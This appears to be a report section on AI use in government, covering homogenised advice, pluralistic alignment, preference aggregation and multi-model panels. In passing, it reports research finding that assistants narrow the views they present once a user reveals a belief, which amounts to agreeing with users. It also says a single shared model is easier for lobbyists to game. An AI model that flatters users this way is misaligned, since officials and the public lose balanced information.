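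The policies in a bandit problem are separate options, but the parts of a real policy affect one another. Fazelpour and colleagues include such interactions in their simulation of AI-driven science, where 100 research teams each make 20 yes-or-no decisions about method and the value of one decision may depend on several others. AI can advise on ten of the 20. In each round, a team copies a successful neighbour, tries a change of its own or asks the AI. The basic AI recommends whatever the most successful team currently does on those ten decisions, regardless of the asking team's other choices.

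This uniform advice reduced the variety of approaches by about 25 percent on average. The advice helped when at least 80 percent of the links between decisions fell within one half of the problem, particularly if teams did not ask too often. At 70 percent or less, it brought little benefit at best, and heavy use did harm. Teams that could explore only five decisions themselves kept a small gain, while those that could explore 15 often gained early but ended up worse off than teams without AI.

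Fazelpour and colleagues tested two remedies. Choosing at random among the top tenth of teams helped only when the two halves of the problem were largely separate. Tailored advice, in which the AI identified the single best change for each team that asked, helped under a much wider range of conditions.

Many policies resemble the harder version of this problem, since a rent subsidy that works in one city may fail in another with different planning rules. That is a reason to distrust uniform advice, but the simulation can't show how large the effect would be in government. Its teams know at once whether a change is an improvement and reject it if it isn't, so bad advice sets them back only one round. A ministry might adopt a bad recommendation and not find out for years. The tailored AI also has perfect information about each team's methods and the results of any change, which no real adviser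 has. Fazelpour and colleagues acknowledge both points, and warn that real personalisation could reinforce people's existing beliefs.

### Damage to public debate and to checks

Legal scholars Gilad Abiri and Emanuel Towfigh argue in *Epistemic Subordination* that democratic debate could suffer even if every decision were accurate. In their account, a model learns mostly from an internet dominated by the majority's languages and assumptions, which become its default. Training compresses the text into billions of numbers that nobody can trace back to their sources. Later adjustments change the model's output but not what it has learned. Minority ways of understanding a problem remain in the model, but only as departures from the default.

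Abiri and Towfigh draw on *Centro Europa 7 v. Italy*, a 2012 judgment in which the European Court of Human Rights held that formal access to broadcasting was not enough and that the content overall should reflect the variety of opinion in society. They argue that if AI becomes a central source of knowledge, democratic debate will start from a range of ideas that training has already narrowed. In their view, rules about speech or a model's answers would come too late, so they want the law to regulate how companies build models.

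The essay does not test any of this on models, and some of its steps are doubtful. Peter and colleagues found that post-training made some policy options far more prominent and others far less so, which means pretraining does not fix the default. If the minority view is still in the model, a user can often bring it out by asking, though only a user who suspects something is missing will ask. The word "majority" is also misleading, because the default reflects the views of whoever publishes most, and most people don't write in English.

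Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues apply a similar argument to government. They claim that when public institutions share one family of models, those models' training data, safety filters and reward functions standardise how officials frame arguments and which claims they treat as legitimate. This is a reasonable inference from research on models, but they provide no measurements from institutions. They also see the opposite danger, that models will adapt to each user and make existing disagreements harder to resolve.

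They also argue that a developer's written principles for its model affect what policy advice it gives and which framings it treats as acceptable. Governments that buy the model take on some of those values, and elected officials have no say in them. This applies even to the developer's own government, though the American neutrality rules suggest that a large enough customer can push back.

Shared models would also make agreement between institutions less informative. Suppose a citizen thinks a proposal is as likely to be sound as flawed. An endorsement from one reviewer who is right 80 percent of the time raises the odds that it is sound to 4 to 1. Three independent endorsements raise them to 64 to 1. If all three repeat one model's judgement, the odds stay at 4 to 1, although the public record shows three approvals. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found a milder effect among ten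 AI judges, whose unanimous agreement was worth about three and a half independent votes.

One shared model would also be easier to manipulate. Hedden and Raghavan cite earlier work in which gaming is most effective against a single evaluation. A lobbyist who knew that the ministry, the legislature and the auditor all used the same model to summarise submissions could test different wordings on it beforehand. Hedden and Raghavan reply that people can game a polyculture too, by concentrating on one firm. That is enough for a job applicant, who needs only one offer, but not for a lobbyist whose proposal must pass three separate reviews.

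The ensemble defence is also weakest here. An ensemble that required three models to agree could block as many flawed proposals as three separate institutions would, but whoever chooses the models and decides what counts as agreement could weaken all three checks with one change. A ministry that wanted to weaken three separate reviews would have to persuade a legislature, a court and an auditor, each of which answers to different people.

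## Three meanings of pluralistic alignment

Governments could try to limit these harms by changing the models themselves, so that offices sharing one model would still see several views of a problem. This is the aim of pluralistic alignment. However, researchers use the term for three different goals, and a model can meet one while failing the others.

### The three definitions

The definitions come from the 2024 roadmap by Sorensen and colleagues, which separates correct answers from reasonable ones. An answer is correct if someone can conclusively verify it, or if the overwhelming majority of people from different backgrounds would agree with it. An answer is reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant part of the population would agree with it.

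Overton pluralism means giving all the reasonable answers. The name comes from the Overton window, a term in political science for the range of policies that the public finds acceptable at a given time. If *W*(*x*) is the set of reasonable answers to a question *x*, and *M*(*x*) is the set of answers the model gives, the condition is

*M*(*x*) = *W*(*x*)

Suppose an official asks whether the country should lower its voting age from 18 to 16. An Overton-pluralistic model would make the case for lowering it, for keeping it, for lowering it only in local elections, and for any other position with serious support.

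Steerable pluralism means that a model adopts a perspective on request. For every perspective *a* in a permitted set *A*, the model's answer *M*(*x*, *a*) must be consistent with *a* or follow from it. If the official asks how a youth charity might see the question, the model could argue that people who pay tax at 16 should have a say in how the government spends it. If the official asks for the case for keeping the age at 18, the model should argue it just as faithfully.

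Distributional pluralism means giving each answer as often as a stated population *G* would:

Pr(*M* gives *y*) = share of *G* that would give *y*

Under distributional pluralism, if 35 percent of adults favour 16, 55 percent favour 18 and 10 percent are unsure, the model should answer 16 in about 35 of 100 conversations. An official who asks once would see only one of these opinions. Two offices that each ask once would get the same answer with probability 0.35² + 0.55² + 0.10², or 43.5 percent. Distributional pluralism would therefore make offices less alike, but chance would decide which answer each office got.

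The distinction between correct and reasonable answers is flawed because a false answer can count as reasonable if it has significant support. Suppose 30 percent of people believe that a vaccine causes a disease, and good studies have shown that it doesn't. An Overton-pluralistic model would have to present their belief beside the truth. Sorensen and colleagues accept that a badly drawn Overton window could produce this kind of false balance. They allow developers to impose further restrictions, and suggest that a model could state how much support each answer has. A public body would do better to look for a correct answer first, and count popular answers as reasonable only if there isn't one.

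### Three kinds of benchmark

The roadmap also describes three kinds of benchmark (standard tests for comparing models), which do not correspond one to one with the definitions. A multi-objective benchmark reports several scores without merging them. One model counts as better than another only if it scores at least as high on every measure and higher on at least one. If one model is more accurate and the other writes more clearly, neither counts as better.

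A trade-off steerable benchmark tests whether one model can change its priorities on request. Testers choose several ways of weighting the objectives, steer the model towards each, and score the result by that weighting. The total is

Σ *f*(*M*ᶠ)

where *f* is a weighting and *M*ᶠ is the model steered towards it. A model that wrote accurate but dense letters whatever its instructions would lose points whenever the weighting favoured plain language.

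A jury-pluralistic benchmark estimates how each member of a chosen group would rate an answer, then combines the ratings by an explicit rule. Different rules can pick different winners. Suppose three jurors rate one briefing 9, 9 and 1, and another 6, 6 and 6. The first has the higher average, 6.3 against 6. The second wins if the rule compares the lowest ratings, or if it multiplies the three ratings and takes the cube root, which gives 4.3 against 6. Someone still has to choose the rule, but others can see the choice and dispute it. Some philosophers deny that anyone can weigh different values on one scale, and Sorensen and colleagues concede that their trade-off benchmarks are incompatible with that view.

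### How many views one answer covers

The best measurement of Overton pluralism comes from asking people whether they recognise their own view in a model's answer. For *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,208 Americans and gave each three of 60 questions. Participants wrote down their view, rated from 1 to 5 how well eight models' answers represented it, and voted on one another's statements. Software then grouped people who voted alike. A model covered a viewpoint if the group that held it gave the answer an average rating of at least 4, and the model's score was the share of viewpoints it covered.

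After adjustment for differences between questions, scores ranged from 0.35 for Gemma 3-27B to 0.42 for DeepSeek V3. On gun control, for example, the software found six viewpoints. The answer from OpenAI's o4-mini covered two of them, which together accounted for about 66 percent of participants. The other seven models' answers covered none.

The scores make models look somewhat worse than they are. Each question had only about 60 participants, and the software divided them into as many as 19 groups, so some "viewpoints" belonged to one or two people. A sensible memo writer wouldn't try to satisfy them all. A second version of the score avoids most of this problem by weighting each viewpoint by the number of people who hold it, but models still do poorly. Satisfying only the largest group on every question would score 0.524, and only DeepSeek V3 beat that.

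Poole-Dayan and colleagues later had Gemini 2.5 Pro predict how participants would rate newer models on the 15 political questions. Grok 4 scored 0.35, GPT-5.1 scored 0.33 and Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.19, so newer models were not clearly better. These are rough estimates, because the same method had overrated Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 0.10. All of these models now have successors.

A model can raise its coverage by listing more views, including baseless ones. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore pairs coverage with a second measure, validity:

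coverage = supported views the model gives ÷ all supported views

validity = supported views the model gives ÷ all views the model gives

If people hold four defensible views and the model lists those four plus four it made up, coverage is 100 percent and validity is 50 percent. Poole-Dayan and colleagues measured only coverage, so their score cannot detect false balance.

They also found that models with higher coverage tended to be the ones that users in an earlier study saw as more politically slanted (a correlation of −0.41 between coverage and neutrality). *Coordinates of Capability* (2026) treats this as proof that covering many views differs from giving safe, centrist answers. The distinction is sound, but a correlation of that size across seven models could easily be chance. If the correlation holds up, a government that tests its suppliers for neutrality, as the American rules encourage,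 might end up favouring models that give bland answers over models that cover more views.

### Whether a model can take a side on request

The largest recent test of steerability gives a model examples of one person's answers and checks whether it can predict the next one. Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) ran such tests in *Spectrum Tuning*, along with others that require a model to adapt to new examples, on three families of open models with 8 to 14 billion weights. Across 76 comparisons between a base model and its post-trained version, post-training significantly lowered accuracy in 35 and raised it in seven.

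The drop was often small. On answers to the World Values Survey, a long-running international poll, Gemma's accuracy fell from 42.1 to 40.4 percent. Its overconfidence, measured as the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy, grew much more, from 1.5 to 22 percentage points. An official who asked such a model to predict someone's views would get a guess that was about as accurate as before but stated with far more confidence.

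Models asked to represent groups may caricature them. In *Emulate or Estimate?*, Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026) had models answer questions about the economy as members of six groups, including Republicans, very liberal people and Protestants. Post-trained models exaggerated the differences between the groups to about twice their true size, while base models shrank them to about 70 percent.

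Critics also worry that a model which can adopt any view will adopt the user's. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (Mundada, Surana and colleagues, 2026) compared models' answers with the claims people made in real online discussions, and found that the answers covered fewer of those claims once the user had revealed a belief. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka, 2026) argues that the main failure of today's assistants is agreeing with users, rather than covering too few views. The low scores on gun control suggest that coverage is a problem too, because those models had not been given a user's opinion to agree with.

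Flattery isn't steerable pluralism, which requires someone to specify the perspective. A product could show the difference by stating which perspective it is applying. This would also help against manipulation, since a supplier or ministry can steer a model through a hidden system prompt.

### Whether answers match public opinion

The 2024 roadmap reported that post-training moved models away from human opinion. Its main evidence came from GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of international survey questions. Sorensen and colleagues measured the distance between people's answers and a model's on a scale where 0 means identical. For American respondents, the distance rose after post-training from 0.37 to 0.53 for Llama 2 13B and from 0.36 to 0.52 for Gemma 7B. *Demographic Pluralism* (2026) uses a version of GlobalOpinionQA with 2,088 questions and 28,763 question-country pairs.

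Those models are now obsolete, but the pattern has held on newer ones. In *Spectrum Tuning*, the post-trained version was further from the target than the base model in 20 of 21 comparisons. The exception was Llama on a task about random draws from an urn. The paper also describes a form of post-training that produces models that mostly match or improve on the base models, so the loss isn't inevitable.

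Grief-Albert and colleagues showed that the result depends on what the model is asked to do. A researcher can have it answer many times as a member of the public and count the answers, or ask it directly what percentage of people chose each option. They tried both methods on 59 questions from a 2019 Pew Research Center survey. The errors below are the share of respondents who would have to change their answers for the survey's percentages to match the model's, averaged over the whole sample and the six groups.

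| Model | Role-play, base | Role-play, post-trained | Direct estimate, base | Direct estimate, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.263 | 0.458 | 0.236 | 0.213 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.248 | 0.372 | 0.278 | 0.285 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.274 | 0.427 | 0.223 | 0.185 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | not tested | not tested | not tested | 0.142 |

Post-training made role-play much worse but usually improved direct estimates. So a post-trained model may estimate public opinion roughly correctly and still fail the formal condition for distributional pluralism, which concerns the answers it gives as its own.

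The base models' advantage at role-play is also less impressive than it looks, because their error was about the same as the 0.271 you would get by assuming that a quarter of people chose each of the four options. They did clearly better than this equal split on a second measure, which gives credit for near misses on an ordered scale. Claude's estimates were much better than the equal split, but Pew had published the survey years earlier, so the model may have seen the results in training.

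The strongest objection to distributional pluralism is that it reproduces prejudice. If a fifth of landlords would refuse a tenant because of her religion, a model that matched landlords would recommend refusing her one time in five. Sorensen and colleagues suggest restricting the model to reasonable answers, but then it no longer matches the population, and its answers depend on who decides what is reasonable. Asking the model to estimate what share of landlords would refuse her avoids most of the difficulty, because the model then describes the prejudice without acting on it.

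### One plural model or many models

All three definitions describe pluralism within a single model. A government could also seek pluralism by having different public bodies use different models, but neither kind guarantees the other.

Suppose every institution that handles the winter heating grant uses the same Overton-pluralistic model. When officials ask why so few households claim the grant, the model lists long forms, embarrassment and late payments, and explains each fairly. Every office now has three explanations instead of one. But if the list leaves out tenants whose rent includes heating, every office will overlook them, and officials will have less reason to search further because the answer looks balanced.

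Someone has to decide what goes on that list. Poole-Dayan and colleagues took theirs from Americans, so it would be an odd standard for a Kenyan ministry to use. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* notes that the target depends on who proposed the views and who judged them defensible, and suggests letting the list vary between groups.

Models can differ from one another and still each be narrow. If the ministry's model always attributes the problem to forms and the auditor's always attributes it to embarrassment, the two bodies start from different explanations, but neither sees both. Comparing the models' average political positions would not reveal this narrowness, because the range of views a model will express is separate from its central position, as *Coordinates of Capability* notes.

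The American survey gives a rough idea of what several models could add. When Poole-Dayan and colleagues counted a viewpoint as covered if any of the eight answers represented it, the score rose to 0.69, compared with 0.43 for the best single model before adjustment. That still left nearly a third of the viewpoints uncovered, and some of the gain is probably luck, since eight answers give a group of two people eight chances to be satisfied.

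### Which meaning fits which official task

A letter that tells a claimant what the law entitles her to should give one answer. Suppose she has 60 days to appeal, and a tenth of the public believes the limit is 30. A model that matched public opinion would put the wrong deadline in one letter out of ten, and a letter that fairly presented both deadlines would leave her unsure which one applied. Sorensen and colleagues themselves give customer support as a setting where distributional pluralism may be undesirable. Steering is useful for setting the letter's language and reading level but should not change its content. If courts have disagreed about what the law means, the office's lawyers should see both readings before the office decides. The letter should then state the decision and explain how to challenge it.

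Distributional pluralism comes closest to what a consultation summary needs, as long as the population it represents is the people who responded. Respondents are seldom typical of the public, and the summary should include that caveat. The model doesn't need to imitate or estimate their opinions, because it can count the actual responses. The count should include hostile or prejudiced comments, as a report of what people wrote.

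Accurate proportions alone would not be enough for the tenants in the heating example, whose problem appeared in 60 of 5,000 responses. If each response fits one of four themes and the summary omits theirs, it covers 98.8 percent of responses but only three of the four themes. An agency should therefore check a summary for both accurate numbers and the coverage that Overton pluralism requires. *PerSpectra*, a benchmark of 3,810 arguments on 100 controversial topics, suggests that models may get the numbers wrong. Models tested on it overestimated the number of viewpoints and misread arguments that conceded a point to the other side.

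A briefing for a divided committee is the clearest case for Overton pluralism. If the subject is the voting age, members need every serious position, including those that would lose a vote. Facts should not be balanced against opposing views. Austria has let 16-year-olds vote in national elections since 2007, and the briefing should state this plainly before setting out the dispute over what other countries can learn from it. Ideally, the clerk would prepare one briefing for everybody, without telling the model who holds which view. Results from Mundada and colleagues suggest that members who each ask their own assistant and mention their party will see fewer arguments against their views. Steering is still useful afterwards, when a member wants the best case against her own position.

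Advice for a minority community calls for steerable pluralism within limits set by the facts. A health ministry might write guidance for Muslims with diabetes who want to fast during Ramadan. A model that reflected national opinion would rarely produce answers from their perspective. One that could be steered to that perspective might cover meals before dawn and the religious exemption for illness, while giving the same warnings about low blood sugar that any patient would get. Muslims also disagree about when the exemption applies, so the guidance should cover the range of their views.

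The tendency to exaggerate differences between groups is a serious risk here, although Grief-Albert and colleagues did not test Muslims. The ministry should have people from the community read the draft. Otherwise, officials could use the same skill to present a policy in a community's own terms without asking anyone in it, even though a steered answer is not evidence that the community agrees.

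## What pluralistic alignment would require

A public body that wanted plural briefings would need more from its supplier than a larger and more varied group of raters. There are five requirements:

1. data that record who disagrees and why
2. a training objective that keeps the disagreement
3. a rule for combining views when there can be only one answer
4. bounds on which views count as reasonable
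5. a way for people to contest all of these choices

Engineers can do much of the work on the first two, but the other three are largely political.

### Data that record who disagrees and why

Raters can choose only among the answers they see. If every answer treats homelessness as a housing problem, the data won't show how many raters would have preferred one about addiction. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, measured how much this matters.

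The team, mostly from Meta, surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday requests, such as for travel recommendations, and chose among four answers to each. Most sets of answers varied along one of two dimensions from the World Values Survey, either traditional versus secular values or security versus self-expression. People in every country differed widely, but the 21 models tested leaned almost entirely towards secular and self-expression values when they answered in English. About 59 percent of people were more traditional, or more concerned with security, than any of the models.

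Asking one model to write four answers at once that represented diverse values worked better than adding randomness to word choice, which did not reliably help. On average, the share of sets with at least one traditional answer rose from 15 to 60 percent, and the share with a security-minded answer rose from 30 to 53 percent.

The wider choice also made preferences easier for models to learn. The researchers had GPT-4o pick whichever answer was closer to a given value, then trained models on its choices. When the candidate answers were sampled independently, even from 21 different models, the trained models beat the originals only about half the time. When the answers came from a single model and were deliberately varied, the trained models won roughly 70 to 90 percent of the time. GPT-4o also judged these comparisons, so the experiment doesn't show that people who hold those values would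 approve of the result.

The team then used this method to collect Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in the same five countries. Two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. At least ten people compared answers to each of 2,582 prompts, so developers can see how opinions differ on the same prompt. Annotators also gave reasons for 44 percent of their choices, which helps distinguish people who disliked an answer's values from people who found it too long.

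Community Alignment is a big improvement on data that record only the winning answer, but it is not a sample of the public's views on policy. The annotators came through a data-labelling company, and the balanced part of the dataset matches populations only on age, gender and ethnicity. Paid annotators may also hold back their own views. *Decentralising LLM Alignment* (Peter and Devlin, 2025) cites research showing that annotators tend to put what they think the client wants first.

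Balancing raters by demographics can miss the main disagreement. In his dissertation, Sorensen grouped raters by values inferred from their earlier judgements and found that these groups were far more predictive than demographic groups of the same size. An agency might recruit equal numbers of young and old people to judge briefings on homelessness and find that both groups are split over personal responsibility.

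The data should also show which choices came from the same person. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys research that treats preference training as a form of voting. It reports that, under fairly mild assumptions, a second comparison from each person is enough to tell whether an even split reflects indifference or firm opposition.

### Training that keeps the disagreement

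Ordinary preference training already contains a voting rule, though developers seldom choose it deliberately. With unlimited data and a separate reward for every answer, it ranks answers by their Borda score, named after an eighteenth-century French mathematician:

Borda(*y*) = average, over rival answers *z*, of Pr(a person prefers *y* to *z*)

Training fits the rewards best when each answer's predicted average win rate equals its actual one. Raising an answer's reward always raises its predicted win rate, so of two answers, the one with the higher actual win rate must have the higher reward.

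This rule tends to favour answers that most people find acceptable over answers that divide them. But adding a near-duplicate answer can change which one wins. Suppose 60 percent of people prefer an answer about housing and 40 percent prefer one about addiction. With only these two answers, housing wins. Now add a second addiction answer that makes the same case less clearly, so that everyone ranks it just below the first. Housing still beats each of the others 60 percent of the time. The first addiction answer beats housing 40 percent of the time and the second addiction answer 100 percent of the time, for an average of 70 percent. The first addiction answer now gets the highest reward, even though nobody's preference between it and housing has changed.

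Near-copies are a practical concern because language models produce many of them. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to answers that closely resemble others. Someone still has to decide which answers count as similar, and a tenant may see a large difference between two framings that look alike to a minister.

Developers can keep more of the disagreement by dividing raters into groups and fitting a reward function to each. One such method, MaxMin-RLHF, trains the model to raise the reward of whichever group it serves worst:

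maximise the smallest value of (average *r*₁, average *r*₂, …, average *r*ₖ)

where *r*₁ to *r*ₖ are the reward functions of the *k* groups. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) includes this among the methods that make the rule for combining views more explicit, but warns that some of this research is not yet settled practice.

Dividing raters into groups still leaves the problem of combining their preferences. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out that pluralistic methods change the structure of the electorate but do not fix the flaws in the voting rule. Each group also has its own minority, whose preferences the group's reward function may override.

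One proposed method avoids fixed groups by fitting a small collection of reward functions whose combined choices reproduce the split among raters. If 60 percent of raters prefer the housing answer, reward functions with 60 percent of the total weight should score it higher. A product could then show several answers, pick the one that suits the user, or draw one at random.

Modular Pluralism, a 2024 design, connected a general model to smaller models trained for particular communities. The general model could summarise what the smaller ones wrote or follow the one that matched a requested perspective. A more recent version, which Peter and Devlin discuss, replaces the smaller models with small sets of weight changes that each community trains and applies to a shared model. This is cheaper, but it may not correct the shared model's errors.

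### When 60 percent and 40 percent keep disagreeing

Suppose the same 60 percent of people disagree with the same 40 percent on ten questions, and a public adviser can give only one answer to each. If every question matters equally, three possible rules give these results:

| Rule | Answers the majority wins | Answers the minority wins | Average per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority decides each question | 10 | 0 | 6.0 |
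| Answers in proportion to numbers | 6 | 4 | 5.2 |
| Serve the worst-off group best | 5 | 5 | 5.0 |

Suppose an AI model must answer ten questions, and the same two-fifths of the public disagrees with the majority on all of them. Majority rule satisfies the most people on every question, but the minority never gets an answer it agrees with. A proportional rule gives the minority its preferred answer on four questions, which overrules most people on those four. Someone also has to choose the four, and an agency could choose the ones the minority cares about least and claim to have been fair.

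The comparison can reverse if the minority feels more strongly. On any one question, the majority's answer pleases 60 people in every 100 and the minority's pleases 40. If those 40 care twice as much, a simple count that counts each of them double shows the minority's answer doing more good, 80 to 60.

*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) develops a training method that makes a model's answers proportional to the population's preferences. The method has a setting that controls how much it favors proportionality over choosing the Condorcet winner, the answer that would beat each of the others in a one-on-one majority vote. In the example, the minority gets its preferred answer on four questions under full proportionality and on none if the model always chooses the Condorcet winner.

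Drawing answers at random doesn't always protect a minority. A maximal lottery, another voting rule, draws an answer using a mix of probabilities that no other mix would beat on average. If one answer beats all the others, a maximal lottery chooses it every time, so the 40 percent again get nothing. Halpern and colleagues report that this rule comes close to the best possible guarantee on average welfare when each person makes one anonymous comparison, but a rule can do well on that measure and still fail the same people repeatedly.

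Many official tasks need none of these rules, since a committee briefing can set out both views and a benefit letter should simply follow the law.

### Which impossibility results apply

The best-known result in social choice theory, Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem, does not apply to the ten questions because each has only two answers. Arrow proved that no rule for combining people's rankings of three or more options can always meet three modest conditions: respecting unanimous preferences, ranking any two options using only people's views of those two, and not letting one person dictate the result. With two options, majority rule meets all three. The theorem would matter if an agency wanted one official ranking of five causes of homelessness, but not if its briefing just explained all five. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* calls results like Arrow's "suggestive but not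 directly dispositive" for preference training.

Majority cycles are a related difficulty. Even when each person ranks three options consistently, different majorities may prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. A single reward score puts answers in one order, so it must contradict at least one of these majorities. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a proof that cycles become almost certain as the pool of annotators grows. That proof can't apply to every pattern of opinion, however. If 60 percent of annotators share the same ranking, their preference wins every vote between two options, so no cycle can occur, however large the pool. Developers should therefore check their data for cycles before treating them as inevitable.

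A less famous result applies even with two answers. Comparisons do not generally reveal how much people care, so they can't identify which answer would do the most good overall. The adviser would not know whether the 40 percent care twice as much or hardly at all. Asking people directly would help, but they could exaggerate. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) studies rules under which nobody gains by misreporting. Its main example is random dictatorship, which adopts the preference of one person drawn at random. The minority would win four of the ten questions on average, but few officials would want to defend a policy chosen by lottery.

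*Proportionality in Ranking Compression* (2026) proves that when a model must represent many people's rankings with just a few, one form of proportionality, which concerns pairs of options, cannot always be achieved. It can be achieved when preferences are single-peaked, meaning that the options lie along a line and people like an option less the further it is from their favourite. Views on the voting age probably fit that pattern, but the causes of homelessness do not lie along any obvious line.

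Finally, a reward function can fail even when all raters agree. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a reward function limited to a fixed set of features can rank one answer above another even though every rater prefers the second. The proof shows that such cases exist, but not how common they are. A buyer could check for this problem by asking how often the reward function contradicts comparisons on which nearly all raters agreed.

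### Bounds on reasonable views

Every pluralistic model needs limits, but a developer can easily mistake one country's rules for universal ones. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Pluralism Evaluation Framework* gives the example of a person who asks how to take khat, a stimulant leaf that people chew socially in Yemen, Ethiopia and Somalia. A less pluralistic model refuses, cites American law and offers an American helpline, while a more pluralistic one explains the custom. For a public health agency, the best answer would probably explain the custom, the health risks and the local law.

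The framework separates what a model can express from what a particular product should say. This distinction is useful to governments because a model needs to understand an extremist argument to help an official rebut it, but a benefits office has no reason to offer that argument to claimants.

In *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses*, Mushkani (2026) proposes a procedure for excluding views. Whoever excludes a view should identify it, give the safety or rights reason, record who made the decision and any dissent, and allow an appeal. One of the paper's examples is a model of urban safety that treats the presence of marginalised people as a danger. An agency should exclude that view even if many residents hold it.

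### Who might choose the views

At present the company makes most of these choices. In a project called Collective Constitutional AI, about 1,000 Americans helped write principles for training a model, which criticises its own drafts against the principles and learns from the results. According to Peter and Devlin, Anthropic acknowledged that the public's principles overlapped little with its own, but adopted only one of the public's principles in later models. They also describe STELA, a project that held group discussions with 44 people. Both projects merged the participants' views into one set of general principles. Public drafting can make a model's rules more representative, but the rules may still not reflect the views of people who lose the argument over a principle.

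The agency that uses the model knows its task better than the company that developed the model does. It could require a housing briefing to cover tenants, landlords and people without homes. But the agency has policies to defend, so it should not have the final say on which criticisms are reasonable.

A legislature is elected and usually has an opposition, and it debates its decisions in public, which the executive need not do for a memorandum such as M-26-04. But a legislature works too slowly to approve a list of views for every briefing, and a governing majority might write its own framing into law. A citizens' panel has no department to protect and could take the time to hear evidence, but its advice would have little effect if the agency could ignore it, as a company largely ignored the American public's principles.

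Laukkonen and colleagues favour leaving such decisions to individual users and communities, with many centres of oversight, because a system that pushes hidden values on people is paternalistic. This argument is good when someone wants advice about their own life, but much weaker when the user is an official, because the official's choice of perspective affects claimants who never see the setting.

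A sensible division of authority would let the legislature set the outer limits and the agency propose the views the model presents for each task. A panel that includes affected people could demand additions, and the agency would have to respond publicly. Officials could ask the model for more perspectives but could not remove any from the standard briefing.

Without a division like this, a government could steer an adjustable model towards its own framing. A ministry might write a system prompt that lists three reasonable options, all compatible with its policy. The briefing would look balanced, so officials might trust it more than an openly one-sided paper. If the ministry also ran the tool for the legislature and the auditor, it could narrow their options in the same way. Publishing the prompt would help, but critics might not spot a slant that came from training or from the choice of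 documents. Letting each reviewing body control its own settings and sources would be safer.

Peter and Devlin face this problem in one of their own examples, a chatbot that informs voters about elections. They want democratic institutions rather than foreign companies to run it, and they want parties, citizens and independent monitors to help design it. They advise against letting each party run its own chatbot because that could create echo chambers. But they accept that a central authority may have to decide if the participants cannot agree. If that authority were not independent of ministers, the government would decide how voters heard about its rivals.

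### Criticisms of the whole approach

Peter and Devlin argue more broadly that inviting more people to take part does not shift power. Companies decide which views count as helpful or harmful, their products make those judgments seem normal, and this strengthens the companies' position. Larger and more diverse datasets do not change who decides how to use them. Anthropic's treatment of the public's principles is decent evidence for this, but it is only one case.

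They propose different remedies for different uses. For video game characters, they suggest that communities train models to represent themselves, license them to studios, and withdraw the models if they object to a storyline. In government, an association of deaf people might control the model that a health ministry uses to draft guidance for deaf people. The association could then refuse to let the ministry use its name for a bad policy.

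They concede that many communities lack the money and skills for this, and that treating every community's values as equally valid could excuse oppression. A community's leaders may also misrepresent its members, much as a company can misrepresent the public. Both their examples are fictional, and they call for tests of how much control communities would gain. Their most useful point for public bodies is probably that consultation matters little unless participants can change or stop something.

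Mushkani raises a different objection, that a model can offer many views while sorting the world into categories nobody was allowed to question. The paper uses the term "ontological flattening" for when a system turns a contested idea into a fixed category that people treat as neutral and find hard to challenge.

One of the paper's cases began with an unusually thorough consultation, in which people from 30 community organisations helped to produce 634 concepts of a good public space over two years. Workshops reduced these to six criteria, such as safety and comfort, and participants then made 37,710 comparisons of computer-generated images. The researchers used majority votes to turn these judgements into pairs of preferred and rejected images, and trained an image generator on the pairs. People preferred the trained generator's images more often than the original's, but many comparisons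 remained neutral. A neutral vote might mean that two images were equally good or that neither could show what mattered, and the training had no way to preserve that difference.

The same thing could happen to the consultation on the winter heating grant. A model could present ministers' and charities' views on forms, payment dates and fraud with perfect balance, and still put comments from tenants whose rent includes heating under "other". Those tenants would need the power to add a theme, because more perspectives on the existing themes would not help them. Mushkani would call this procedural pluralism, as distinct from variety in the model's answers.

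One objection is that every summary needs categories, and an agency that reopened them after each complaint would never finish. Mushkani accepts that compression is necessary, and considers it legitimate if the agency limits its use, explains it, keeps a record of dissent and lets people appeal. People could still contest who counts as affected, since that is also a category. Mushkani therefore proposes that the agency treat its decisions as provisional and say in advance what would cause it to revise them.

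The evidence for this approach is thin. The cases all come from Mushkani's own related projects and concern images of urban spaces, and the paper acknowledges that nobody has shown its framework improves results. Participation also takes time, and people may tire of it, especially if they are not paid. But governments could build on their existing consultations, appeals and judicial review. An agency could start by publishing its proposed themes before a model sorts consultation responses into them, and giving respondents a few weeks to object.

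## Running several models in parallel and comparing their answers

Pluralistic alignment depends on developers changing how they train models. An agency can look for variety sooner by buying several existing models, having each answer the same question separately, and comparing the answers. A group of models used this way is called a model panel. Agencies might have different reasons for keeping several models, and an arrangement that serves one purpose well may do nothing for another.

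### Five designs

An agency with a spare supplier normally uses one model and keeps another ready in case it loses the first. This protects against outages, price rises and bans, but it does not reveal the main model's mistakes, because nobody asks both models the same question.

In a majority vote, every model answers and software takes the most common answer. This removes mistakes that only a few models make, but not those that most of them make, and it discards a correct answer that only one model gives. Voting also requires answers that software can count, so it suits a yes-or-no question about eligibility better than a memo on homelessness.

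A judge model reads the other models' answers and scores them or picks the best. It can handle free text, and it may detect a contradiction or a missing step. But it is unreliable on questions it would get wrong itself. Kim and colleagues found that judges underrated models more accurate than themselves, because a judge that would answer a question wrongly marks the right answer as a mistake.

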